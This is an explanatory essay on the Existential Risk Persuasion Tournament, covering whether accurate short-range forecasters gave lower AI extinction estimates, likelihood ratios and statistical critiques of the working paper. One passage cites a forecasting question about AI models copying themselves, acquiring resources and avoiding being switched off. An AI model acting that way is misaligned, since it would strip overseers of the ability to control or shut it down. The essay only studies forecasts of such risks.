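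Karger had expected something like this. He told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that the results would probably be "muddled", and that the experts might do better on AI because it was moving faster. He also said that superforecasters have shown their skill in fairly normal times, which is a good reason to trust them if the future is fairly normal. He saw more reason to trust the specialists if AI is changing the world so quickly that only people at the frontier can follow it.

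The AI results support the specialists on this point. But the olympiad forecast and the other three are all about how capable AI would become, not whether capable AI would kill anyone. Some of the averages may also come from very few people, since only two AI experts answered the question on computing power.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. This is a good reason to give the group medians more weight than the forecasts of any single participant, even an impressive one. However, nearly everyone expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, so the median forecast of AI progress was too low as well.

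Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts didn't beat the trend rule either, and there is only weak evidence that it did slightly better than the no-change rule.

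Short-range accuracy is hard to use for judging forecasts of extinction, because a person who always expects things to stay the same will do well on most questions about the next two years. The same habit would lead them to say that human extinction from AI is nearly impossible, and their good record would be no reason to believe them.

### Whether the accurate forecasters worried more or less

The most important result in the 2025 analysis for the dispute over AI is that it found no link between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The researchers divided participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. They also calculated the correlations between accuracy and estimates of several long-run risks, which were all close to zero and not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded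 that short-range accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence" about whose long-range estimates to believe.

So neither sceptics nor worried experts can claim that the better forecasters in the XPT were closer to their view of AI risk. This counts against the idea that poor forecasting is the main reason for high estimates of AI risk, since the least accurate quarter of participants should then have been clearly more worried than the most accurate quarter.

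A weak link could still exist, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill, and most people answered only some of them. Random error in a score makes its correlation with anything else look smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of AI risk is 0.3, the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.25, and people report their risk estimates perfectly. The observed correlation would then be 0.15, but with 150 people the margin of error is about 0.16 either way, so researchers could easily miss the relationship.

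This may also explain why the reciprocal scores and the short-range results seem to conflict. If both measured a single forecasting skill, the people with accurate short-range forecasts should also have given lower estimates of risk. That pattern might have appeared with more questions. Alternatively, predicting peers and predicting events may be fairly separate skills, which would leave less reason to give extra weight to the 16 superforecasters and five experts.

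Overall accuracy may also combine the wrong questions. The researchers' main comparison uses overall short-range accuracy, which includes forecasts about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, but someone might forecast AI very well and energy very badly. It would be useful to know whether the people who were most accurate about AI gave higher estimates of AI risk, although there would be even fewer questions to judge them on.

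A much longer record might not help much with very small probabilities. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so would report 1% for a one-in-a-million danger. If the true probabilities of the events they forecast were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score.

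That number is so large partly because the two people in the essay forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck would affect both in nearly the same way, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. But FRI has only 38 resolved questions, so someone who enormously exaggerates tiny risks can still have an excellent record on ordinary questions.

One reader of FRI's announcement looked at records from outside the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing about his 2023 forecasting contest, had singled out a few forecasters who did particularly well, including Samotsvety and Metaculus. Both had given higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader thought there was a decent chance that some groups reliably beat superforecasters and also worry more about AI, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters may share a community.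 The records are reasonable evidence against the view that all good forecasters are sceptics, but they support little beyond that.

### Why near-term agreement leaves the dispute open

Even knowing exactly how accurate everyone's short-run forecasts were might not settle the argument, because the most and least worried participants made similar forecasts about the near future. The working paper describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the two groups, according to a passage a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Karger also mentioned some differences in his interview, but found the similarity more surprising.

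To see why this matters, imagine a reader who thinks the worried camp and the sceptical camp are equally likely to understand AI correctly. The odds are 1 to 1. When a question resolves, the reader should update them like this:

new odds = old odds × (worried camp's probability of the result ÷ sceptical camp's probability of the result)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. The table uses invented forecasts of whether an AI system will pass a difficult exam by 2024.

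| Worried camp's forecast | Sceptical camp's forecast | Chance the worried camp is right, if AI passes | If AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |

A result helps the reader choose between the two camps only if they gave different forecasts. When both say 80%, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever happens. It is also 1 when both say 10% and the AI passes, though both camps would be badly surprised and should probably expect faster progress from then on. As Morris notes, this requirement applies equally to results in 2030 and the dispute about 2100.

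The experts and superforecasters disagreed about some AI benchmarks, and those results should be some evidence of whose long-run estimates deserve more weight. The experts' probability for the olympiad gold medal was 3.7 times the superforecasters', so a reader who was 50% confident in the experts would become about 79% confident. Multiplying the ratios for all four benchmarks gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which seems decisive.

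The formula allows such multiplication only when the results are independent, and these are not. All four benchmarks rose mainly because language models improved quickly, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The result also favours the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, but a reader could accept that view and still agree with the superforecasters that capable AI is unlikely to kill everyone. In the postmortem survey, superforecasters remained much less worried than the experts even when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

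FRI looked for better questions in its 2023 debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters, who began about 25 percentage points apart. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that learning the answer to the best short-range question from the debate would narrow the gap by only about one point, on average, by 2030. This disappointed him because he had hoped that disagreements about the near future would explain the disagreement about the distant future.

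One of the questions shows how an event can be very important and still unlikely to resolve anything. It asked whether an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude by 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that this would raise their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. For their forecasts to be consistent, their estimate if it doesn't happen must be

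(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.09%

The sceptics therefore expected their estimate of the risk to stay almost the same. But they said in advance that it would rise tenfold if the event happened.

One of the XPT's questions for 2030 has a similar imbalance. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio is 9 in the experts' favour, and if he doesn't, it is 99 ÷ 91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour. Only a yes would therefore be strong evidence about the speed of AI progress.

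In her interview with Karger, Rodriguez raised another problem with short-range questions. Superforecasters may be especially good at them, while specialists may know more about what technology could do over 50 or 100 years. If so, a tie on short-range questions would be some reason to trust the experts more on long-range ones. But as Hadshar points out, there is little evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts are, or about which group is likely to be better at them.

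### What The Unjournal's evaluators asked for

The Unjournal published two reviews of the tournament's working paper in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on 29 July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on 1 August. *Deep Analysis*, the AI-written comparison of the paper's two versions, quotes The Unjournal's summary of the criticisms. The evaluators thought that the confidence intervals didn't capture the uncertainty properly, that the authors hadn't estimated dependence or carried out statistical inference, and that their methods of combining forecasts were inappropriate. They also asked whether the authors had dealt adequately with dropouts.

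Dependence matters because teammates can influence one another, and 88 forecasts then contain less information than 88 separate opinions. A standard approximation for the effective number of forecasts is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of people, m is the size of each team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' forecasts. With 88 people in teams of 11 and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 88 ÷ 3, or about 29. A confidence interval that allows for this would be about 1.7 times as wide. The formula applies to averages and is only a rough guide for medians, and the 0.2 is invented, but it shows that even modest agreement within teams can matter.

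According to the summary quoted in *Deep Analysis*, the authors had not responded in writing to the evaluations, and the 2025 journal article added a formal statement on data availability and materials for repeating the analysis but kept the same confidence intervals and added no measures of dependence. In a comment under FRI's announcement, The Unjournal invited the authors to reply and said that the evaluators, or the AI that compared the versions, might have been wrong. The authors may also have had good reasons for leaving the analysis as it was, since a journal article has little room and the journal's reviewers may have asked for other changes.

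Some of the missing statistical tests would be easy to run for the top reciprocal scorers. A researcher could shuffle the scores among the superforecasters thousands of times, each time calculating the median estimate of extinction risk from AI among the 16 highest scorers. If that median was almost never as low as the real group's 0.088%, chance would be a poor explanation for the real result. Shuffling scores only within teams would help to separate the effect of a person's score from the effect of having sceptical teammates.
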